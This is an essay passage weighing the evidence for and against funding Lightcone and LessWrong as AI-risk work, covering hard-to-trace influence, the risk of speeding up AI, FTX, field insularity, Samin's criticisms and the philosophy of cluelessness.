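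Collison's remark praises Gwern's judgement, and Gwern also has his own website. Cummings's remark is the strongest evidence of influence of the three, because he was in government at the time and connected one post to one set of decisions. But it concerns a pandemic, and an evaluator would still want to know whether other advisers were giving the same warnings that week.

Habryka also claims that LessWrong's ideas have heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He says that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an early LessWrong poster and has credited Yudkowsky, and that Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI attended a CFAR workshop in 2015. Some of Anthropic's leaders read the forum or write on it. This is fairly strong evidence that the community influenced these people, though it doesn't show whether the influence was good. But the current LessWrong team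 started in 2017, so much of the influence came before the work that today's donors fund.

Kokotajlo, who supports Lightcone, expects LessWrong to matter less in future because people can now discuss advanced AI in many other places. He compared its earlier effects to large drops in an eye-dropper and its present ones to large drops in a bucket. He still considered it one of the best places to donate. Even so, evidence from when hardly anyone else discussed advanced AI probably overstates what the forum adds now.

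Some of Habryka's claims have no evidence outsiders can examine. He guesses that 1% of the past year's 1,000 most important conversations in the San Francisco Bay Area, or about ten, took place at Lighthaven during its events. If Lightcone could describe even three of them, with the participants' permission, donors could judge whether they mattered.

### The same people in several organisations

The claims are also hard to separate because the organisations share so many people. Kokotajlo has said that he first heard about AI risk through an earlier version of LessWrong and learned to think seriously about it on the current version. As a philosophy student, he had tried to discuss it at his university, with limited success. He later led the team behind AI 2027, paid Lightcone to build the website, and, with his wife, gave Lightcone $10,000. Alexander and Soares have also given money to Lightcone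 or recommended it, and Soares helped direct grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round.

If Kokotajlo is right about what he learned from LessWrong, Lightcone's share of the credit for AI 2027 might be larger than 30%, because that figure covers only the presentation. Another forum might have served him just as well, and then Lightcone would deserve no extra credit. His account suggests otherwise, since he tried the obvious alternative and it didn't work. But he can't know whom he would have met if LessWrong had closed in 2017.

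The overlap also means praise for AI 2027 and praise for Lightcone often come from the same social circle, so several endorsements may be weaker evidence than the opinion of one journalist or official with no connection to either.

A donor could partly get round the problem by asking about tasks instead of organisations. It is nearly impossible to say whether AI 2027 would have existed without the community around LessWrong, but other web designers could help to answer whether the AI Futures team could have found another good designer in early 2025. Habryka says he knows of no other team that could have done a comparable job, but he has an interest in the answer.

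### Ideas that travel without citations

Academics are expected to cite their sources, so researchers can sometimes trace a technical idea to its origin. One donor to Lightcone described watching a class taught by David Bau, a well-known professor who studies the inner workings of AI models. Bau was teaching the "logit lens", a method for seeing, partway through a model's calculation, what it is about to predict. He opened the LessWrong post that had introduced the method and took the students through it.

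Officials and executives rarely credit the sources of their ideas. Habryka believes that Elon Musk's views on AI owe a lot to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which drew heavily on ideas from LessWrong. If Musk then repeats one of those ideas to a senator, the senator will probably credit Musk, and an aide who puts it in a bill won't credit anyone. A survey of the aides would miss LessWrong's influence, even if the idea had started there.

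It is also easy to make the reverse mistake and see influence where people arrived at the same idea separately, particularly when the idea is a fairly obvious response to the same technology. Anyone who sees a chatbot explain chemistry may wonder whether it could help make a chemical weapon. Habryka has the sense that ideas developed on LessWrong substantially influenced the discussion of Californian and European AI laws. To support this, he would need to find something in those debates that first appeared on the forum and that other people were unlikely to think of themselves, such as an unusual term, an odd example or a distinctive mistake.

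Such a search would miss much of the influence, because people usually restate an idea in their own words and drop its unusual details. It could show that LessWrong had at least some effect on a law, but finding nothing wouldn't rule out an effect.

### A year that happened only once

Even with complete records, an evaluator couldn't observe what 2025 would have been like without AI 2027. She could compare it with other years, but AI was changing too quickly for any two years to be much alike. Historians of Pugwash have slightly better options. A commenter on the case study suggested comparing Pugwash with a similar conference, or listing all the major Track II dialogues and seeing what became of each. This would at least show how often governments reached agreements without help from scientists.

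Publishers can run a small test of a work's influence by randomizing when its translations come out. Lightcone and the AI Futures team plan to work on a sequel to AI 2027. They could translate it into 12 languages, publish six translations chosen at random, and hold back the other six for two months. If the sequel changes the national debate in countries where people mostly read in their own language, news coverage of AI risk should rise more in the first six languages during those two months.

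Twelve languages is a tiny sample, but it could reveal a large effect. There are 924 ways to choose six languages out of 12, so if the sequel made no difference, the six early languages would have the six largest increases in coverage only once in 924 times. A smaller effect would probably go undetected, and readers of the English version could start a debate in countries where the translation hadn't appeared yet. The experiment also couldn't measure the sequel's effect in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are and where Lightcone most wants to have an effect.

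## Harm, and not knowing whether the effect is good

Publishing the sequel to AI 2027 in six languages before six others might show that it increased news coverage of AI risk, but not whether the extra coverage made a catastrophe less likely. Most of the measures in earlier sections have the same gap, because the evaluator assumes that another reader or career change is good.

In his 2025 appeal, Habryka assumed for the sake of his estimates that the ideas Lightcone spread would improve the world, but said he definitely didn't think this was obvious. He guessed that the attention AI 2027 received had done good, although he agreed with critics that its timelines were too short.

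A mistake about direction can matter more than a mistake about size. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm:

expected value = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the chance of good is really 50%, the project's expected value is zero, and at 40% it is −2 units. But if the evaluator has the chances right and has overestimated both the good and the harm tenfold, its expected value is still 0.2 units.

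Doubling the size of the project would raise its expected value from 2 to 4 units, and so would raising the chance that it is good from 60% to 70%. A donor who could learn beforehand whether the project was good would fund it only if it was, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6 units. The information would therefore add at most 4 units, twice the project's expected value without it.

### Speeding up the technology

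Warnings that AI will soon transform the world may lead some readers to try to make it safer and others to build it or invest in it. In his 2024 appeal, Habryka wrote that many LessWrong readers had got rich by acting on what they read there, for example by buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia early. He meant this as evidence that the forum is often right, but it also suggests that the forum led some readers to invest in AI. However, buying existing shares gives a company hardly any new money to spend.

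Founders matter more than shareholders. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building human-level AI, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been needling a critic, but he was in a position to know about OpenAI, and his account fits the other signs that LessWrong's ideas influenced AI executives.

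The community's influence on ordinary researchers is harder to trace. The journalist Jasmine Sun attends the AI industry's parties and conferences and interviews researchers off the record. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours in 2026 that talented people were joining a few companies partly because people in AI tell each other that anyone without shares in a leading company will have no economic power in future. Some of the researchers do the work even though they think it might kill everyone. But Sun was describing beliefs that circulate throughout the industry, and the salaries would attract people even if LessWrong had never existed.

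People who care about existential risk disagree about whether founders who started AI companies partly out of concern for safety have helped. Defenders argue that somebody would have built the technology anyway, and that cautious people at leading companies can study the most advanced models, show competitors that precautions are commercially viable, and get governments to listen. Critics answer that each new company adds a competitor, attracts more investment, and gives its founders a financial reason to believe they should continue. Both sides can cite Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 for companies to coordinate the pace of progress. Defenders would say that governments listened because he runs a leading company, while critics would say that he was asking for relief from a race his company had joined.

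The disagreement is about how much each extra year of preparation reduces the risk of catastrophe, and how many years sooner a company causes advanced AI to arrive. Suppose each extra year lowers the risk by one percentage point. A company that brings advanced AI forward by two years then has to reduce the risk by more than two points in other ways to do good overall. If its rivals would have built advanced AI just as soon without it, any reduction is a gain, but nobody knows how soon they would have built it.

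### Trainees who join AI companies

Training programmes may add to the same race. In the first MATS survey, 78% of respondents worked on alignment and about 1% on making AI more capable. To cancel out the good done by the alignment researchers, the people in the 1% would have to do, on average, about 78 times as much harm as the average alignment researcher does good. That is possible if impact is heavy-tailed, but then one of the alignment researchers could equally well have an exceptional impact.

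Deciding who belongs in the 78% is harder. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. It makes models behave more as their users want, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. A follow-up study would probably count an alumnus who works on the method at an AI company as a success, but someone who thinks it did more to speed up AI than to make it safe would subtract him. Similarly, OpenAI's high score in the 2020 survey counts in favor of community building only if OpenAI has been good for the world.

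### Unpopular messengers

Daniel Kokotajlo, who supports Lightcone, has worried that a serious concern can suffer when it is associated with unpopular people. For example, an official who might have taken AI risk seriously if a colleague had raised it may instead first hear about it from people she finds strange or arrogant. The next person who raises it then has to overcome that impression. Surveys of people who work in the field would not include her, so their low share of negative answers is weak evidence about this kind of harm.

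There is a little evidence that the association has a downside. *Deciding to Win* asked Lightcone to publish a disclaimer saying that it had hired Lightcone only to build a good website quickly, and that this didn't imply support for Lightcone's other activities or philosophical views. So at least one client wanted some distance from Lightcone, though this doesn't show that any reader of the report would have minded the association.

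Forecasts with early dates could do similar damage. If 2027 passes without anything like the events in AI 2027, opponents of regulation will be able to cite the title as a failed prediction, even though AI 2027 presented its story as one possibility.

### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, went into finance to give his earnings away, an idea that effective altruists had encouraged. In 2022 the Future Fund, which he funded, began making large grants for work on AI and other long-term risks. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, think this money helped bring the community's ideas into the mainstream that year. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the fund dissolved, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

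A 2021 study of career changes would have listed Sam Bankman-Fried among effective altruism's greatest successes. If Open Philanthropy had surveyed him, whatever led him into finance might have received ten impact points, multiplied by an enormous weight. A year later, customers of his exchange, FTX, could not withdraw billions of dollars. He might have gone into finance and committed the fraud without ever hearing of effective altruism, but that doubt applies just as much to the careers evaluators count as successes.

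Grantees lost money they were counting on, and some, including Lightcone, had to settle with the bankruptcy estate. The damage to the field's reputation is much harder to measure because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month. Interest in AI risk rose steeply afterwards, and Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong". It might have been stronger without the scandal, but comparing 2022 with 2023 can't separate the effects of the two events.

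### A field that thinks alike

Ahmed and colleagues describe the people who work on AI safety as a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at its forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions, and concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, and chooses a job at an AI company because of what she reads on them. Her idea of which problems matter has come from the same community at every step.

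Community-building could do harm by drawing researchers to the same ideas, even if those ideas are good. Suppose there are five approaches to making AI safe, each with an independent 20% chance of working, and one team is enough to find out whether an approach works. Five teams on five approaches have a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of at least one success. If discussion on a forum leads all five teams to work on the same approach, the chance falls to 20%. The number of researchers stays the same, and the number of posts about the approach probably rises.

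The field may be less uniform than this suggests. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarises interviews with 17 experts about how advanced AI might go wrong and what to do about it. Many gave the traditional answer that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals. But the interviewer found more opposition to such views than expected, and thought outsiders would underestimate how divided the field is. The sample was small, and some important organisations weren't represented.

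People can also disagree about many things while sharing an assumption. Drexler, a researcher who has long written about advanced technology, complains that studies of AI safety assume any sufficiently capable AI will resemble an animal, although no evolutionary struggle for survival has shaped it. He thinks the field has mistaken possibilities for inevitabilities. If he is right, counting disagreements among experts could miss a mistake they share.

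Another sign of insularity would be that nobody outside a research group checks its results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, read ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break its main result. Allowing for the small sample, he estimated that at most 28% of such papers would do so. But the test is too strict, because a new paper can't cite a replication that doesn't exist yet. Navaie also did all the scoring himself and had no comparison group of other AI papers. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations.

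Whether the community has narrowed anyone's thinking depends on where they would otherwise have worked. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own institutions lost academia's drawbacks, and perhaps also some of its strengths. But universities and companies have biases too, so a student who never found LessWrong might have ended up with different blind spots. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes a complaint, from the journal issue that included Ahmed's study, that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science.

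### Mikhail Samin's case against Lightcone

Samin, a former donor to Lightcone, took part in the Inkhaven residency in November 2025. He published his case against funding Lightcone at the very beginning of the residency because he didn't want to use anything it taught him against its organisers.

One of Samin's objections is about who gets to use Lighthaven, which had hosted an event with Altman as a speaker. Samin reports that when he asked about this, Habryka said Lightcone would also be fine with renting the space to AI companies that wanted to recruit people to make AI more capable, perhaps at a higher price, as a kind of tax. Some of Samin's friends regretted their donations when they heard this, because they thought they were supporting a venue meant, in its website's words, to "improve humanity's long-term trajectory".

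Suppose an event costs Lightcone $100,000 and an AI company would pay up to $200,000. Lightcone normally takes half the difference, but adding a tax could raise its gain from $50,000 to nearly $100,000, and the extra money would pay for other work. However, the harm from faster AI progress would fall on everyone else, and even the most the company would pay might not cover it. Someone estimating Lighthaven's value from its revenue would count the booking as a benefit unless they deliberately excluded it.

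The other main objection is about trust. Samin told Habryka about a third party's plans, hoping the two would coordinate, and afterwards asked him not to use the information for anything else. Habryka refused. In the messages Samin published, Habryka said he wouldn't make the information public but would take it into account in his own plans. He said people could ask him for confidentiality in advance, and he would usually say no. He considered it corrupt to accept information he could use only for other people's benefit. Samin thinks Habryka learned in earlier jobs that secrecy protects people who do harm, and partly agrees, but he thinks even rivals should be able to share plans safely when they have a common goal.

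Samin didn't say who the third party was or what it was planning, so outsiders can't judge who behaved better. Several commenters complained about the missing details, including one who also advised against donating to Lightcone. A donor can still ask whether people will tell Habryka less in future, which would matter because Lightcone tries to fix other people's coordination problems. It helps that Habryka states his policy openly, but Samin only learned about it after sharing the information.

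Samin also thinks LessWrong should cost much less to run, though he isn't confident about this. Some of the money pays staff to sort through AI-written submissions. Habryka's team was divided over rebuilding the site's code, which took about eight months of staff time. Samin wouldn't feel bad about giving money to the website as a thank-you. His complaints are mostly about the venue and the man in charge.

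### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers have raised a more general version of the worry about whether this work does good or harm. *The Cluelessness Objection* sets out a well-known argument by James Lenman, which starts from the claim that we have no idea what the long-term effects of our actions will be. If that is true, it is hard to see how anyone could choose actions by their consequences.

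In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of case. Suppose you help an old woman across the road. This delays several people by a few seconds, and some of them later conceive a different child as a result. Everything that child and her descendants do is then partly a result of your help. These effects don't fade with time and almost certainly don't add up to zero. If there are 10,000 of them, each equally likely to be one unit good or one unit bad, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero.

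But you have no reason to expect the total to be good or bad. Helping the woman could lead to a future dictator, but it is equally plausible that walking past her would. The unknown effects therefore cancel out in expected value, though not in fact, and you can decide based on the effects you foresee. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

Complex cluelessness, by contrast, arises when there are reasons to think that one option will tend to have much better long-term effects, reasons to think that the other will, and it is unclear how to weigh them. In Greaves's bednet example, saving children may increase the population, or it may lead parents to have fewer children. A larger population may do harm through overcrowding, or good through new inventions. The arguments on the two sides aren't symmetrical, so a donor has no grounds to assume that they cancel out.

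A conference on AI risk involves both simple and complex cluelessness. The organisers can ignore their simple cluelessness about which guests will miss a train home. Whether the conference sends more people into safety research or into a race to build AI is a matter of complex cluelessness. The effect of a forum like LessWrong is too, because the story that reading it led people to start AI companies is not balanced by an equally plausible story that closing it would lead them to do so.

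Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, asks what a donor should do if the evidence doesn't justify settling on one probability. He represents her beliefs as the set of probabilities she considers reasonable and applies the "maximality rule", which requires her to prefer one option to another only if the first has the higher expected value under every probability in the set.

Take the project that does either 10 units of good or 10 of harm. If the donor thinks the chance of good is between 55% and 65%, the project's expected value is between 1 and 3, so she should prefer funding it to doing nothing. If her range is 45% to 65%, the expected value is between −1 and 3, and the rule lets her either fund it or do nothing.

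Mogensen mainly compares donating to bednets with donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish. Saving a life is better than granting a wish, but he argues that even a minute change in the chance of human extinction would outweigh this difference, and nobody knows which donation makes extinction more likely. He concludes that a donor who cares only about doing the most good doesn't have to prefer the bednets.

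He expects something similar to hold for work aimed directly at preventing extinction, such as spreading awareness of the dangers of AI. There is no good evidence that this work achieves its purpose, and intuitive guesses have a poor record where people can check them. This contradicts the claim that a rational altruist has to fund LessWrong, but it gives donors no reason to stop, since the rule permits both funding it and not funding it.

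The argument depends on how wide the donor's range is. Mogensen says he can't prove that it must be wide enough, so he relies on intuition. He also doesn't insist on the maximality rule. He is inclined to believe that effective altruists have the right priorities, though he can't find a satisfactory theory that supports those priorities. In contrast, *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal cluelessness* argues that he understates how uncertain we are.

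### Choosing anyway

The simplest reply is to act on a best guess. Greaves says this may be correct. She points out that people face the same kind of uncertainty when they choose a job or decide whether to have children, and most manage without much distress.

A donor who refuses to settle on a single probability can also miss a guaranteed benefit, which Mogensen illustrates with a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga. In a version with grants instead of bets, the first grant does 15 units of good if AI progress is slow and 10 units of harm if it is fast, and the second does the reverse. Funding both does 5 units of good either way. But a donor who will say only that the chance of fast progress is between 10% and 90% may reject each grant when it comes up, because each looks harmful at one end of her range. A donor with a single best guess would always fund at least one.

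But donors who act on their best guesses can make opposite decisions because of a small difference of opinion. If two equally well-informed donors put the chance that a forum like LessWrong does good at 55% and 45%, the first should fund it and the second should be willing to pay to have it closed. Asking more people may not help, since many people with an informed opinion about LessWrong learned about AI risk from it.

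Another reply is to look for projects that are good on many different views. In this invented example, the columns are three views that a donor takes seriously:

| Good done by each project | AI is dangerous and near | AI is dangerous but decades away | Warnings mostly speed AI up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forum that spreads warnings | 10 | 10 | −5 |
| Independent checks of safety research | 2 | 2 | 2 |

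If she gives each view a one in three chance, the forum has an expected value of 5 units and the checks have 2. The checks do better only if she gives the third view more than a 53% chance. So someone who is willing to use probabilities can lose a lot of expected value by avoiding every possible harm. For someone who is unwilling to use them, the checks are at least better than doing nothing on all three views.

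Evaluators also can't easily be sure that any project belongs in the second row. For example, better checks might make companies more confident in their AI systems and lead them to release new ones sooner. Evaluators who look more carefully for long-term effects will find fewer projects that look good on every view.

Donors can also pay for capacity, such as trained people, savings or a venue, and decide later how to use it. This is attractive if they expect to learn which effects are good. Suppose the 60:40 project costs nothing to stop, and L is the chance that its funders find out the direction before it has had any effect, and stop it if it is harmful. Its expected value rises to:

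L × 6 + (1 − L) × 2 = 2 + 4L

A one in four chance of learning in time raises the project's value from 2 units to 3. But the funders have to be willing to act on bad news, and by then the project will have staff who believe in it and donors who don't want to admit they were wrong. Some of the effects may also be impossible to undo by then, since nobody can make readers forget that powerful AI might be near.

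Some kinds of capacity are easier to redirect than others. Savings can go to any cause. Researchers can change topics, but they choose their own employers, and an AI company may offer far more than a charity can. Lighthaven is very flexible because Lightcone can rent it to a different client every week, but Samin objects that one of those clients might be an AI company.
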